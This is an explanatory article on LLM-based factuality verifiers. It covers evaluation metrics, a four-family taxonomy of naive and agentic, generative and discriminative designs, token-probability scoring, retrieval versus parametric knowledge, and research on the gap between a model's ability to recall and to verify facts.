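# Four families of LLM factuality verifiers and where each breaks down

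## What a factuality verifier does and how it is measured

A factuality verifier is a system that judges whether a claim or an answer to a question is true. Most recent verifiers use large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and they usually check what another LLM has written.

Factuality verifiers exist because LLMs produce false statements as fluently as true ones, an error called hallucination. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a set of factual questions from law, health, business and other fields, the most accurate model listed in early November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, answered 68% correctly. Models differ far more in how they handle questions they cannot answer. The benchmark's hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that are not correct, which also include partial answers and refusals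 to guess. The lowest rate listed was 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports rates of 59% and 55% for OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. If a model with a rate of 59% gets 60 of 100 questions right, it gives about 24 wrong answers and partly answers or declines the other 16. Someone reading the 84 full answers has no easy way to tell which 24 are wrong.

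Verifiers have three main uses. They can grade a model's answers on a benchmark in place of humans. They can also choose among candidate answers. *DiVA* (Huang, Yang and Arase, 2026) had small Llama models write 16 answers to each question and kept the one its verifier rated most factual. Finally, verifiers can supply the reward in training, which shifts a model's behaviour towards whatever scores well. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval* (Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues, 2026) proposes this use for its verifier.

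### What goes in and what comes out

A verifier's input is often a question and an answer. In an example from Huang and colleagues, the question is who was US president in the year Citibank was founded, and the answer to check is "Barack Obama". The bank was founded in 1812, so the right answer is James Madison. One kind of verifier returns a verdict in words, here that the answer is incorrect. Another returns a score, here 0.19, where higher means more factual. Unlike the verdict, a score can reflect how wrong an answer is. For example, "James Monroe" is also incorrect, but he took office only five years after the bank's founding, while Obama took office almost two centuries after it.

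Other verifiers take a single claim without a question. The verifier that Vazhentsev and colleagues describe might return 0.98 for "The Eiffel Tower is located in Paris", an estimate of the probability that the claim is true. Huang and colleagues, however, train their scoring layer only to rank better answers above worse ones, so a score of 0.19 for Obama does not mean there is a 19% chance that he was president in 1812.

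For longer texts, many verifiers first split the text into atomic claims, statements that contain one checkable fact each. "Marie Curie, born in Warsaw in 1867, won two Nobel Prizes" contains three, about her birthplace, her birth year and her prizes. Each claim has to make sense alone. A verifier that sees only "She won two Nobel Prizes" can't check it, because it can't tell who "she" is. Vazhentsev and colleagues filtered their test claims for this problem. The size of the unit checked also changes the result. In *Language Models Hallucinate, but May Excel at Fact Verification*, Guan, Dodge and colleagues (2023) had people check short encyclopedic paragraphs written by GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model. About 37% of the sentences were factual but only 23% of the paragraphs were, because a paragraph counted as factual only if every sentence in it did.

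A verifier can get the knowledge it needs from two places. Parametric knowledge is what a model can draw from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, without looking anything up. Retrieval means fetching text from a search engine or a stored collection of documents while checking a claim. The difference in accuracy can be large. On FEVER, a set of claims based on Wikipedia, Guan and colleagues found that the open model FLAN-T5 judged 93.8% of claims correctly with ten retrieved passages and 74.4% without them. Verifiers fall into four families according to where their knowledge comes from and what form their output takes.

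### Truth and faithfulness

A verifier that reads a supplied text can establish only whether the text supports the claim. Researchers call this property faithfulness. For example, *FaithLens* (2025) instructs LLM judges to decide whether a document supports a statement, or at least strongly implies it. A wrong statement can pass if the document is also wrong.

An unfaithful statement is often also untrue. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of an article reporting that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and a summary stating that the regulator rejected it. But a claim can match its source and still be false, and *HalluLens* (2025) gives outdated knowledge as one cause. Huang and colleagues' verifier can use, among other sources, a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, which supports the claim that Angela Merkel is Chancellor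 of Germany. That claim stopped being true in 2021.

A true claim can also lack support in the text. Benchmark reference answers are often only a word or two long, so they leave out nearly everything that is true about the subject. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, define two criteria and measure the gap between them. Under the faithfulness criterion, an answer is a hallucination if it contains any claim the reference doesn't support. Under the factual correctness criterion, it is a hallucination only if a claim contradicts the reference or gives a specific detail that is false. For example, if the question is who wrote *Hamlet* and the reference is "Shakespeare", the answer "Shakespeare, who was born in Stratford-upon-Avon" fails the first criterion but passes the second. If the answer gave London as his birthplace,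 it would fail both.

Valjakka and colleagues labelled 900 answers from three small models by hand for factual correctness, then had LLM judges label the same answers. The human annotator marked 147 answers from one of the models, Mistral-7B, as correct. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 flagged 144 of these as hallucinations when its prompt set out a faithfulness criterion, and 40 when the prompt set out a factual-correctness criterion. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 28 and 24 under the same two prompts, so the wording of a prompt does not determine which criterion a judge will apply. The judges seem to flag correct answers because of the extra true detail in them. When the researchers removed the elaborations from a set of answers, the share of correct ones flagged under the faithfulness prompt fell from 52.9% to 23.2%.

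A text may also neither support nor contradict a claim. Many verifiers can then abstain, often with the label "not enough information". *LLMpedia* (2026), a project that checks encyclopedia articles generated from an LLM's memory, allows the verdicts "supported", "refuted" and "insufficient", and reserves "refuted" for evidence that contradicts the claim. If the claim is that a company was founded in 1850, a page that gives the date as 1920 refutes it, but a page with no founding date is insufficient evidence. Without that rule, a judge tends to call the claim false in the second case too. Human annotators also abstain. Those in Guan and colleagues' study searched Wikipedia and found no evidence for or against a quarter of the sentences in GPT-3.5's paragraphs.

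### Measuring verdicts

Accuracy, the share of a verifier's verdicts that are right, is misleading when a test set has unequal numbers of true and false claims. In BoolQ-FV, one of Guan and colleagues' test sets, 433 of the 613 statements are true, so a verifier that labels every statement true would score 70.6%. FLAN-T5, using only what it learned in training, scored lower, at 56.0%.

Two rates get round this by treating the classes separately. The true-positive rate is the share of false claims that the verifier flags as false. The false-positive rate is the share of true claims that it flags by mistake. Given ten false claims and ten true ones, a verifier that flags eight of the false and three of the true has rates of 80% and 30%. (The labels are a matter of custom. *VerifierBench* (2026), a test of programs that check the work of AI agents, counts acceptance as the positive, so a false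 positive there is bad work let through.)

Balanced accuracy is the mean of the true-positive rate and the true-negative rate (the share of true claims that the verifier passes). In the example, it is (80% + 70%) / 2, or 75%. The verifier that calls everything true scores 50%, because it catches no false claims and passes every true one. *VerifierBench* rescales balanced accuracy so that a verifier that always gives the same verdict scores 0 and a perfect one scores 100.

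A single number can hide a high false-positive rate, which is the share of true claims a verifier wrongly flags. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested verifiers on 2,526 bibliographic references, some real and some fabricated. On the main public portion, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 91.6% of the fabrications and DeepSeek-V3.2 caught 91.1%, but Sonnet wrongly flagged 16.1% of the real references and DeepSeek 70.2%. Suppose 20 references in 1,000 are fabricated, about the rate that *HALLMARK* takes as realistic for a conference. Each verifier would then correctly flag about 18 fabrications, but Sonnet would also flag about 158 real references and DeepSeek about 688. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, would be about 10% for Sonnet and under 3% for DeepSeek. Because precision depends on how common false claims are, *HALLMARK* compares verifiers on their detection and false-positive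 rates, which do not.

Balanced accuracy depends on how abstentions are counted. *Beyond Balanced Accuracy* (2026), a study of models that inspect drone images of power lines, proves that systems with the same balanced accuracy can fail in quite different ways. In claim verification, for example, three verifiers would all score 75%: one that misses half the false claims, one that flags half the true ones, and one that abstains on a quarter of each class but is otherwise perfect. The third score counts abstentions as failures, as *VerifierBench* does with missing decisions. For the LLMs in their main comparison, Kim and colleagues instead leave abstentions out of the rates and report coverage, the share of items on which the verifier gave a decision. A verifier can score very well when abstentions are left out by abstaining on hard cases, so the rates should be reported with coverage.

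### Measuring scores

A verifier that returns scores needs a threshold to turn them into yes-or-no verdicts. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the scores separate true claims from false ones without fixing a threshold. The curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold varies. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly drawn true claim scores higher than a randomly drawn false one, with ties counting as half. Random scoring has an expected AUROC of 0.5.

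Suppose a verifier gives two true claims scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two false claims scores of 0.6 and 0.2. The true claim scores higher in three of the four true-false pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 0.75. A threshold of 0.5 would flag one false claim and one true one, for a balanced accuracy of 50%, which is no better than chance. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 raises it to 75%. A poorly placed threshold probably also explains FLAN-T5's result on BoolQ-FV, where its accuracy was below that of the verifier that calls everything true, even though its AUROC was 0.656 against 0.5.

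Calibration is how closely a verifier's stated confidence matches how often it is right. About nine in ten claims that a calibrated verifier scores at 0.9 are true. The usual summary, expected calibration error, groups claims into bins by score, takes the gap in each bin between the average score and the share of true claims, and averages the gaps, weighted by bin size. If a verifier scores ten claims at 0.9 and another ten at 0.6, and six in each group are true, the gaps are 0.3 and 0, so the error is 0.15. Kim and colleagues, who apply the measure to a tool's confidence in its verdicts, regard anything below 0.05 as excellent and anything above 0.2 as unreliable.

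A verifier can be good on one of these measures and poor on another. For example, halving every score doesn't change the AUROC but makes a well-calibrated verifier poorly calibrated. Of the twelve LLMs that judged without tools in Kim and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest false-positive rate, 5.0%, but one of the worst calibration errors, 0.297. Sonnet 4.6 had three times as many false positives but a calibration error of 0.041.

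### Measuring rankings

A verifier used to pick the best of several answers needs to rank them in the right order. Huang and colleagues built a benchmark for this, FGVeriBench, which has 1,679 questions, each with a correct answer, an incorrect one and one in between.

Precision@1 is the share of questions on which the verifier ranks the best answer first. With three answers per question, random ranking puts the best one first a third of the time, so a useful verifier must score above 33.3%.

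Kendall's tau looks at the whole order. It takes every pair of answers, counts the pairs that the verifier puts in the right order, subtracts the pairs in the wrong order, and divides by the number of pairs. Three answers make three pairs. Without ties, the number of pairs in the right order is 3, 2, 1 or 0, and tau is therefore (3 − 0)/3, (2 − 1)/3, (1 − 2)/3 or (0 − 3)/3. No other values are possible. In the Citibank example the correct order is Madison, Monroe, Obama, and a verifier can produce six orders:

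| Verifier's order | Pairs in right order | Tau | Best answer first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madison, Monroe, Obama | 3 | 1 | yes |
| Madison, Obama, Monroe | 2 | 1/3 | yes |
| Monroe, Madison, Obama | 2 | 1/3 | no |
| Monroe, Obama, Madison | 1 | −1/3 | no |
| Obama, Madison, Monroe | 1 | −1/3 | no |
| Obama, Monroe, Madison | 0 | −1 | no |

Random ordering gives an average tau of 0. The second and third rows have the same tau, but only a verifier that produces the second would give the user the right answer. Precision@1 is therefore the more important measure for answer selection, while tau also measures how well a verifier separates slightly wrong answers from very wrong ones. Benchmarks report the average over all questions, often multiplied by 100. On that scale, an average tau of 60 means that the verifier put 80% of pairs in the right order.

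The scheme doesn't work with ties. A verifier that can only call an answer correct or incorrect must give at least two of three answers the same verdict, so Huang and colleagues reworded the prompts of such verifiers to ask for a score or a ranking. The reference rankings are also imprecise. Three graduate students checked the order of the answers, and the team dropped any question where at least two of them rejected the order, but the agreement rate among the three was only 64.8%. A verifier's tau may fall short of 1 partly because people can reasonably disagree about which of two flawed answers is worse.

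## The two distinctions that make four families

Two properties determine which family a verifier belongs to. The first is where it gets its knowledge while judging. A naive verifier receives only the claim, or the question and answer, and relies on parametric knowledge alone. In an agentic verifier, a model decides what to search for, reads the results and decides when to stop. The second property is the form of the judgement. A generative verifier writes its judgement as text, usually some reasons followed by a verdict. A discriminative verifier has a trained scoring layer, a small set of weights on top of a language model, which turns the model's internal activations into a number or a class.

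| | Written verdict | Trained score |
|---|---|---|
| **Memory** | naive generative | naive discriminative |
| **Search** | agentic generative | agentic discriminative |

The last step alone determines the form of the judgement. An agentic discriminative verifier writes search queries and notes, but its judgement is the number from the scoring layer.

### Where the classification comes from

Huang and colleagues published this classification in January 2026, in the paper that introduced DiVA. Neither distinction was new. For example, *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) had already contrasted generative verifiers with discriminative ones for checking solutions to maths problems. Huang and colleagues combined the two distinctions, though not in a simple two-by-two table. They list four existing designs, give a weakness for each, and add DiVA as a design meant to avoid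 all of these weaknesses.

| Design | Knowledge | Output | Stated weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive generative verifier | memory | written verdict | fails on claims beyond what the model knows |
| Agentic generative verifier | search | written verdict | gives no fine-grained scores |
| Agentic generative scorer | search | written number | limited by what the model can generate and by a lack of scoring data for training |
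| Naive discriminative verifier | memory | trained score | often relies on spurious statistical cues |
| DiVA (agentic discriminative) | search | trained score | none listed |

The extra row is the generative scorer, a generative verifier that writes a number, for example from 1 to 10, instead of a verdict. It searches and writes, so it shares a cell with the agentic generative verifier in the two-by-two table. The list doesn't include a naive generative scorer, but anyone can make one by asking a chatbot without search to rate an answer out of ten.

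Huang and colleagues also compare the designs on agentic reasoning, external knowledge, fine-grained scoring and training efficiency. They credit the naive generative verifier with agentic reasoning but not external knowledge. That verifier can't search, so "agentic" must mean something weaker here than in the names of the designs, presumably that the model reasons in writing before it gives a verdict.

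DiVA is the only design with all four features, which is unsurprising because its inventors made the comparison. The comparison omits running cost. A naive discriminative verifier would probably be the cheapest to run, because it needs no searches and generates no text.

### One question, four verifiers

One of Huang and colleagues' test questions asks for the famous bridge in the city where the composer of the opera *La costanza trionfante degl'amori e de gl'odii* was born. The composer is Antonio Vivaldi, the city is Venice and the bridge is the Rialto. The verifier has to rank three answers: "Ponte di Rialto", which is correct; "Venice", which names the right city but no bridge; and a sentence that names the Ponte Vecchio, which is in Florence.

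The naive generative verifier had to explain itself first and then rank the answers from its internal knowledge. It correctly stated that Vivaldi came from Venice, but wrongly wrote that the Ponte Vecchio was a famous bridge there and ranked that answer first. It also accepted the Rialto as correct but ranked it second for being "less specific", and it ranked "Venice" last. Only one of the three pairs is in the right order, so Kendall's tau is −1/3.

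The written explanation has some value even here, because a reader who knows Florence can see exactly where the reasoning went wrong. But it doesn't show whether the model lacked the fact or had it and failed to use it when a fluent sentence offered a different connection.

A naive discriminative verifier would take the question with one answer at a time and return only a number for each. If the number for the Ponte Vecchio was too high, a user couldn't tell whether the model was wrong about the composer, the city or the bridge.

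With search, a verifier can break the question into steps. In the search log that Huang and colleagues print, DiVA first queries a local copy of Wikipedia for the opera's composer. It then runs three web searches. The first confirms that the composer was Vivaldi, the second gives his birthplace, and the third, for the famous bridge in Venice, returns a page on the Rialto. With these results, an agentic generative verifier would write an explanation and then a ranking of the three answers, while an agentic generative scorer would write an explanation and then a number from 1 to 10 for each answer. DiVA, the agentic discriminative verifier, returns a decimal for each answer, and on this question it ranks all three correctly.

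### Reading off the probability of "Yes"

Some verifiers take their score from the probabilities an LLM computes when it generates text, so the model doesn't have to write the score or use a separate scoring layer. An LLM generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Before each token, it computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the logits into probabilities. A developer can therefore ask the model whether an answer is correct and use the probability it gives to the token "Yes" as the score.

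Zhang and colleagues describe both this method and the usual discriminative one. Their discriminative verifier takes the logit z of one special token and returns σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), a number between 0 and 1. Their generative verifier returns the probability of "Yes". If "Yes" and "No" are the only tokens with any real chance of coming next, that probability equals σ(z(Yes) − z(No)), which is the same function applied to the difference between two logits instead of a single logit. With logits of 3 and 1, for example, the score is σ(2), or about 0.88.

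The training is also nearly the same. The discriminative verifier learns to score correct solutions higher and incorrect ones lower, while the generative verifier learns to predict "Yes" after correct solutions and "No" after incorrect ones. When the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" sum to 1, the two training objectives have the same mathematical form.

Zhang and colleagues still have good reasons to call their verifier generative. The words "Yes" and "No" carry meaning from the model's original training, so the model gives a usable score even before it is trained as a verifier, whereas a new scoring layer gives noise until it is trained. The verifier can also still write text. Zhang and colleagues trained it to produce solutions as well as check them, and in one version it writes out its reasoning before the "Yes" or "No". Later work mostly follows their usage. *GenSelect* (Toshniwal, Sorokin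 and colleagues, 2025) defines discriminative models by their specialised classification layers and generative ones by their use of token probabilities. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) also classes token-probability methods as generative.

Reading a model's probability for an answer can work much better than asking it to write a score. Zhou and Li tested whether models could pick which of two responses fits a user's stated preferences, a matter of style rather than truth. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, chose correctly in 66.8% of pairs when they read its probability of "Yes", but in only 43.8% when it wrote a score for each response. A Qwen model with more than thirty times as many parameters reached 58.1% with written scores. Part of the gap probably comes from ties, which are common with written scores and count as errors in this test.

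*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how ties arise. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash compared two attempts at speeding up a database query, one correct and one not, 100 times. When the model wrote scores from 1 to 5, it preferred the correct attempt 12 times and tied 88 times. The researchers then averaged the five possible scores, weighting each by the probability the model gave it. (If a model gives 60% to a 4 and 40% to a 5, it writes 4, but its weighted average is 4.4.) The ties disappeared, and the correct attempt came out ahead 69 times and behind 31 times. Breaking the 88 ties by coin toss would have given about 56 correct choices, so the probabilities held some information that the written scores had lost. With a 20-level scale, the correct attempt came out ahead 77 times. As Kwok and colleagues note, a finer scale preserves more of what the model already computes but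 adds no information about the attempts.

A verifier that returns a probability can still give what is in practice a binary verdict. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026), a study of memory in AI agents, used the same yes-or-no method on Google's Gemma and other open models and got scores that were almost all close to 0 or 1. In an audit of 153 judgements, the losing word had a median probability of about one in ten billion.

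Written reasoning makes the problem worse. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) found that when a judge writes an explanation before its verdict, the explanation already determines the verdict, so the probability of the verdict token only reflects what the model has just written. Zhang and colleagues' reasoning verifier gets a more graded score by writing 32 separate explanations and averaging the probability of "Yes" across them. If the explanations disagree, the average falls in the middle.

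One must also decide which tokens count as a "No". *Auditing the Judge* (2026) found that a careless matching rule picks up 765 tokens in Gemma 3's vocabulary, including " November", but that the choice of rule changed AUROC by at most 0.0011 across six tests.

A score computed from token probabilities also doesn't necessarily estimate how likely a claim is to be true. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) separately sums the probabilities of tokens that mean "true" and tokens that mean "false". If the two most likely tokens give different verdicts, the model's certainty is the difference between the sums, so sums of 0.70 and 0.25 give a certainty of 0.45. If the two tokens agree, the certainty is 1. A claim that the model confidently labels false therefore scores as high as one it confidently labels true.

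Token-probability verifiers fit best in the generative family, although their output is a number. They judge using the model's ordinary prediction of the next word, so they need no new layer and can write out their reasoning before judging.

### Form of output and training are separate choices

The word "discriminative" combines a form of output, a number or class, with a way of getting it, training a scoring layer on labelled examples. The two don't always occur together. Kwok and colleagues get fine-grained numbers from a model without extra training. Zhang and colleagues train a verifier on labelled solutions, but its output is still the next word.

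*Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification* (2026) combines training, written text and a continuous score. Its model writes a critique and then a score token, and the method averages the possible scores, weighted by their token probabilities. It does this because LLMs handle decimals awkwardly. A model that learns to write "3.8" produces a "3", a point and an "8" as separate tokens, so you can infer little about the whole score from the probability of the "3". A model limited to whole numbers has to round 3.8 up to 4.

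*VERDI* (2026) has no single place in the table because its verdict is generative and its confidence score is discriminative. An LLM judge compares a claim with a document and writes a step-by-step analysis ending in a verdict. A logistic regression, a simple trained classifier, then turns features of that analysis into the confidence score.

The distinction matters for interpreting DiVA's lead over the generative designs in its own tests, which Huang and colleagues attribute to how easily a discriminative model learns fine-grained scoring. They trained the scoring layers on labelled answer pairs but only prompted the generative verifiers, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of a scoring layer from the benefit of training. When Zhang and colleagues trained both kinds of verifier and tested them on maths problems and word puzzles, the generative ones did better. This is evidence against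 the idea that a scoring layer is inherently better, though the result may not carry over to factual claims, where written reasoning can't supply a missing fact.

### Having evidence and controlling the search are separate too

"Agentic" also covers two things, access to outside evidence and control over the search for it. The simplest system with access but no control runs a single fixed search, using the claim as the query, and gives the results to a model for a verdict. FLAN-T5 judged claims this way, using ten retrieved Wikipedia passages. Such a verifier is neither naive nor agentic, since it has outside evidence but the model never chooses a query.

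A fixed search is likely to work poorly for the Vivaldi question. A page about the Rialto Bridge is unlikely to mention a minor opera of 1716, so a search for the question's words may never return that page. An agent can find the composer first and then search for the bridge.

In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, from simple baselines to the two top systems in a 2025 fact-checking competition, on four datasets of claims. Accuracy rose by 14 to 22 points when they replaced the evidence found by search with the evidence annotated in the datasets.

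*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) found little benefit from letting the model steer the search. The study checked 293 claims with one small open model, varying the search method while keeping the final judging step nearly constant. When the collection held only a few relevant passages, a single search found complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. More elaborate methods used two to nine times as many model calls without a consistent gain. With full collections, including some 20 million Wikipedia passages, the accuracy of the single search fell by 17 to 29 points, and none of the methods that let the model steer the search made up the loss. The study could have missed a modest gain because it tested so few claims. Still, the two studies together suggest that finding the right evidence matters more than whether the model steers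 the search.

Researchers also disagree about how much control makes a verifier agentic. At each step, FIRE (2025) either gives a verdict on a claim or, if it isn't confident enough, writes another search query. Usmanova and colleagues call it agentic, and *DeepFact* (2026) describes it as an agentic loop. But *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) groups it with fixed pipelines, because FIRE handles each claim separately and follows prompts rather than a search strategy learned in training. *EAVer* reserves "end-to-end agentic" for its own verifier, which learns when to search and reuses what it finds across related claims. Under the definition at the start of this section, FIRE is agentic, since the model chooses its queries and decides when to stop.

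A classifier that receives a document has evidence but no control. *R2VC* (2026) uses one as a component, which reads a claim together with a retrieved passage and returns the probabilities that the passage supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. A fixed formula then combines these with other signals, such as how well the citations match. The output is discriminative, but the verifier fits neither row of the table. Huang and colleagues nevertheless count among discriminative verifiers one that checks responses against supplied context as well as common knowledge, and they describe the whole group as short of knowledge. That criticism holds for a classifier working from memory, but the weakness of a classifier given a good document is that it depends on whoever chose the document.

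LLM judges can rely on what they learned in training even when they are given a reference answer, although comparing two answers should require no factual knowledge. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and told LLM judges to grade by the reference provided. On science questions with randomly chosen replacements, the accuracy of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B fell from 96.0% to 36.2%. It often rejected answers that matched the reference because the reference conflicted with what it had learned in training. Accuracy barely dropped when the replacement was the answer the judge itself would have given. OpenAI's GPT-5 was far more reliable, going from 97.6% to 95.3%. *Task Matters* (2025) found that the older GPT-4o also tended to rely on its training, but warns that stronger models may be more prone to this, so GPT-5's result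 may not hold for every capable judge.

Agentic verifiers can also rely on memory, because they can choose not to search. Zheng and colleagues' verifier first rates its confidence in each claim. If its confidence is high for every claim in a group of related claims, it judges the group directly. Otherwise, it searches. This helps keep it to about three searches per response, compared with 38 for FIRE. But it works as a naive verifier for the claims it doesn't look up. If it were confident that the Ponte Vecchio is in Venice, it wouldn't run the search that could correct the mistake.

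## What it means for a claim to lie at the edge of a model's knowledge

A verifier that judges from memory depends on what its model knows. Knowing a fact can mean being able to state it when asked, or being able to recognise it when someone else states it. A person who can't name the capital of Kazakhstan, for example, may still pick Astana from a list. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) found in *The Future of Facts* that language models gain and lose these two abilities at different points in training, so a model can often check a fact that it can't state. This difference is called the generation-verification gap.

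A claim lies at the edge of a model's knowledge when the model's parametric knowledge of the fact is thin, outdated or absent. The edge depends on whether the model has to produce the fact or recognise it, because a model can recognise some facts that it can't produce.

### Measuring recall and recognition

Davidson and colleagues measure recall by generative utility, U_G, the average probability that the model gives the correct answer to a question. Verification utility, U_V, combines two rates: A, the share of true statements that the model accepts, and R, the share of false statements that it rejects. It also depends on α, the chance that a user brings a false statement:

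U_V = (1 − α)A + αR

When α is 0.5, U_V equals balanced accuracy. At other values, a verifier that always gives the same verdict can score well, as with plain accuracy, so the researchers subtract the score of the better trivial strategy, always accepting or always rejecting:

U_V′ = U_V − max(α, 1 − α)

GPT-5.4 accepted 80% of true statements and rejected 88% of false ones when verifying some basketball scores. At those rates, if half the statements are false, U_V is 0.84 and U_V′ is 0.34. If only one in ten is false, U_V is 0.81, but always saying yes would score 0.90, so U_V′ is about −0.09. About a third of the verifier's rejections would be correct, but a user who believed every statement would make fewer mistakes than one who followed the verifier. A verifier with these rates beats both always saying yes and always saying no only when between about 19% and 87% of statements are false.

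The result also depends on which false statements the test uses. A model can reject "The capital of France is Banana" without knowing the capital, so "The capital of France is London" is a fairer test.

Recognition is probably easier than recall because the model only has to choose between two words, such as "true" and "false". To recall a fact, it has to pick a series of correct tokens from its whole vocabulary.

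### What happens to a fact during training

Outsiders can't count how often a commercial model saw a given fact in training. Davidson and colleagues therefore invented 150 facts, 25 in each of six subjects such as medicine and politics, and wrote ten differently worded training sentences for each. One invented fact is that a drug called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. They trained eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on the sentences, using a smaller and a larger model from each of the Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2 families. As training went on, they asked each model to state the facts and to judge proposed answers, using questions that didn't appear in the training data.

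A model might learn to answer yes whenever a question contains an invented name, so the researchers also asked whether Hoibalbali cures malaria. The models mostly passed such checks, but rejecting a made-up cure for a real disease is probably easier than telling two made-up cures apart.

Every model learned to verify facts before it learned to produce them. For part of the training, a model could judge statements about a fact well above chance but almost never produce the fact. More training usually closed this gap, though in the smaller Phi-4 model it lasted throughout training. Developers could not tell from the training loss, the error measure they watch, when the gap opened or closed.

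When the models were then trained on about 1,000 unrelated factual sentences, their recall of the invented facts collapsed, while verification declined more slowly and levelled off at a higher accuracy. Larger models and models that had trained for longer on the invented facts kept more of their ability to verify.

Forgotten facts can leave a trace, which may explain this. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, taught a Qwen3 model twenty invented facts one after another. When they taught each fact by repeating the same statement, the model later failed every question about a fact in 54 cases. In the median case, a plain statement of the fact kept 69% of the log-probability it had gained when the model learned the fact. The model could no longer answer questions about the fact, but it still assigned the statement a higher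 probability than it had before training.

In the last phase, Davidson and colleagues rewrote the training sentences to give a new answer to each question and trained the models on them. When asked for the fact, the models gave the new answer and almost never the old one. When asked to judge answers, they accepted both the new one and the old one. The researchers call this a "multi-verse" state, and it probably arises because nothing in the new sentences marks the old answer as wrong. Ordinary text has the same gap, since articles about a company name its new chief executive but few add that the previous one no longer has the job.

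### Three regimes of coverage

If a model needs more exposure to recall a fact than to recognize it, facts can fall into three groups. With too little coverage in the training data, the model can neither produce nor verify a fact. With more coverage, it can verify the fact but not reliably produce it. With plenty, it can do both.

Davidson and colleagues looked for these regimes in the GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 families, which OpenAI and Google have since replaced with newer models. They used three kinds of record from 2002 to 2024: closing values of the S&P 500 share index, which the media cover heavily; NBA basketball scores, which get less coverage; and winning Mega Millions lottery numbers, which few people write about after the draw. They made false statements by altering the true values slightly, such as changing a basketball score by one to ten points. All the events took place before the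 models' training cutoffs, the dates at which their training data end.

Older events mostly fell in the first two regimes and recent ones in the third. Share prices reached the third regime earliest, and lottery numbers never fully reached it. This fits the theory, but the researchers assumed the differences in coverage rather than measuring them. The false statements may also have been harder to spot in one set than in another. The trend over time within each set is therefore better evidence than the comparison between sets.

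The third regime may explain why some earlier work found no gap. Yuda Song and others tested Qwen-2 on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and saw no advantage for verification. If those facts appeared often enough in the model's training data, both abilities would already have levelled off.

NBA games from around 2013 fall in the middle regime for GPT-5.4. At low reasoning effort, it gave the right score for 50% of them, accepted 80% of true scores and rejected 88% of false ones, with margins of error of 5 to 7 points. Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about a score, Alice is right, and they ask the model about each score separately. If the two judgements are independent, multiplying the rates gives the chance of each outcome:

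| | Model rejects Bob's score (88%) | Model accepts Bob's score (12%) |
|---|---|---|
| **Model accepts Alice's score (80%)** | Alice wins: 70.4% | both accepted: 9.6% |
| **Model rejects Alice's score (20%)** | neither accepted: 17.6% | Bob wins: 2.4% |

The model picks one winner in about 73% of disputes, and that winner is Alice 97% of the time. In the other 27%, it accepts both scores or neither, so the user can at least see that it hasn't settled the dispute. The two judgements may not be independent, since they concern the same game, but with these rates Alice's chance of winning a dispute must still be between 68% and 80%.

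Most verifiers check only one side of such a dispute. If only Bob asks, the model accepts his false score 12% of the time, and if only Alice asks, it rejects her true score 20% of the time. Neither gets the warning that comparing the two verdicts would give.

### The bias towards yes

GPT-5.4 rejected these basketball scores somewhat too often. Across all three kinds of record, however, it erred toward accepting statements, accepting 82% of true ones but rejecting only 64% of false ones. Davidson and colleagues define affirmation bias as the first rate minus the second, which is 18 points here. A model that accepts every statement has a bias of 100 points, and one that is equally accurate on true and false statements has a bias of 0.

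They measured the bias for three sizes of model from each company, at low and medium reasoning effort. Each cell gives the percentage of true statements accepted, the percentage of false statements rejected, and the bias in points, calculated before rounding:

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 82 / 64 / +18 | 90 / 61 / +29 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 71 / 54 / +18 | 91 / 43 / +49 |
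| GPT-5.4 nano | 49 / 29 / +20 | 69 / 17 / +52 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82 / 83 / −1 | 86 / 84 / +2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89 / 75 / +14 | 90 / 77 / +13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 78 / 56 / +22 | 63 / 63 / 0 |

More reasoning made the GPT models more likely to accept a statement, whether it was true or false. It made little difference to the two larger Gemini models. The smallest Gemini model lost its bias, but mostly because it accepted fewer true statements. Recall hardly changed in any of the six models.

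The smaller models come from distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. Distillation hurt recall more than verification, which widened the gap between them. In the Gemini family, the bias towards yes appeared only in the distilled models. In the GPT family, the bias was about the same at every size when effort was low. Distillation may not be the only cause, since Flash Lite also stores its weights at lower precision.

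GPT-5.4 nano refused most requests to produce a less-covered fact, which was sensible because it almost never got one right. But no model, including GPT-5.4 nano, refused to judge a statement. A model that declines to answer when it lacks the knowledge may still confidently judge someone else's answer.

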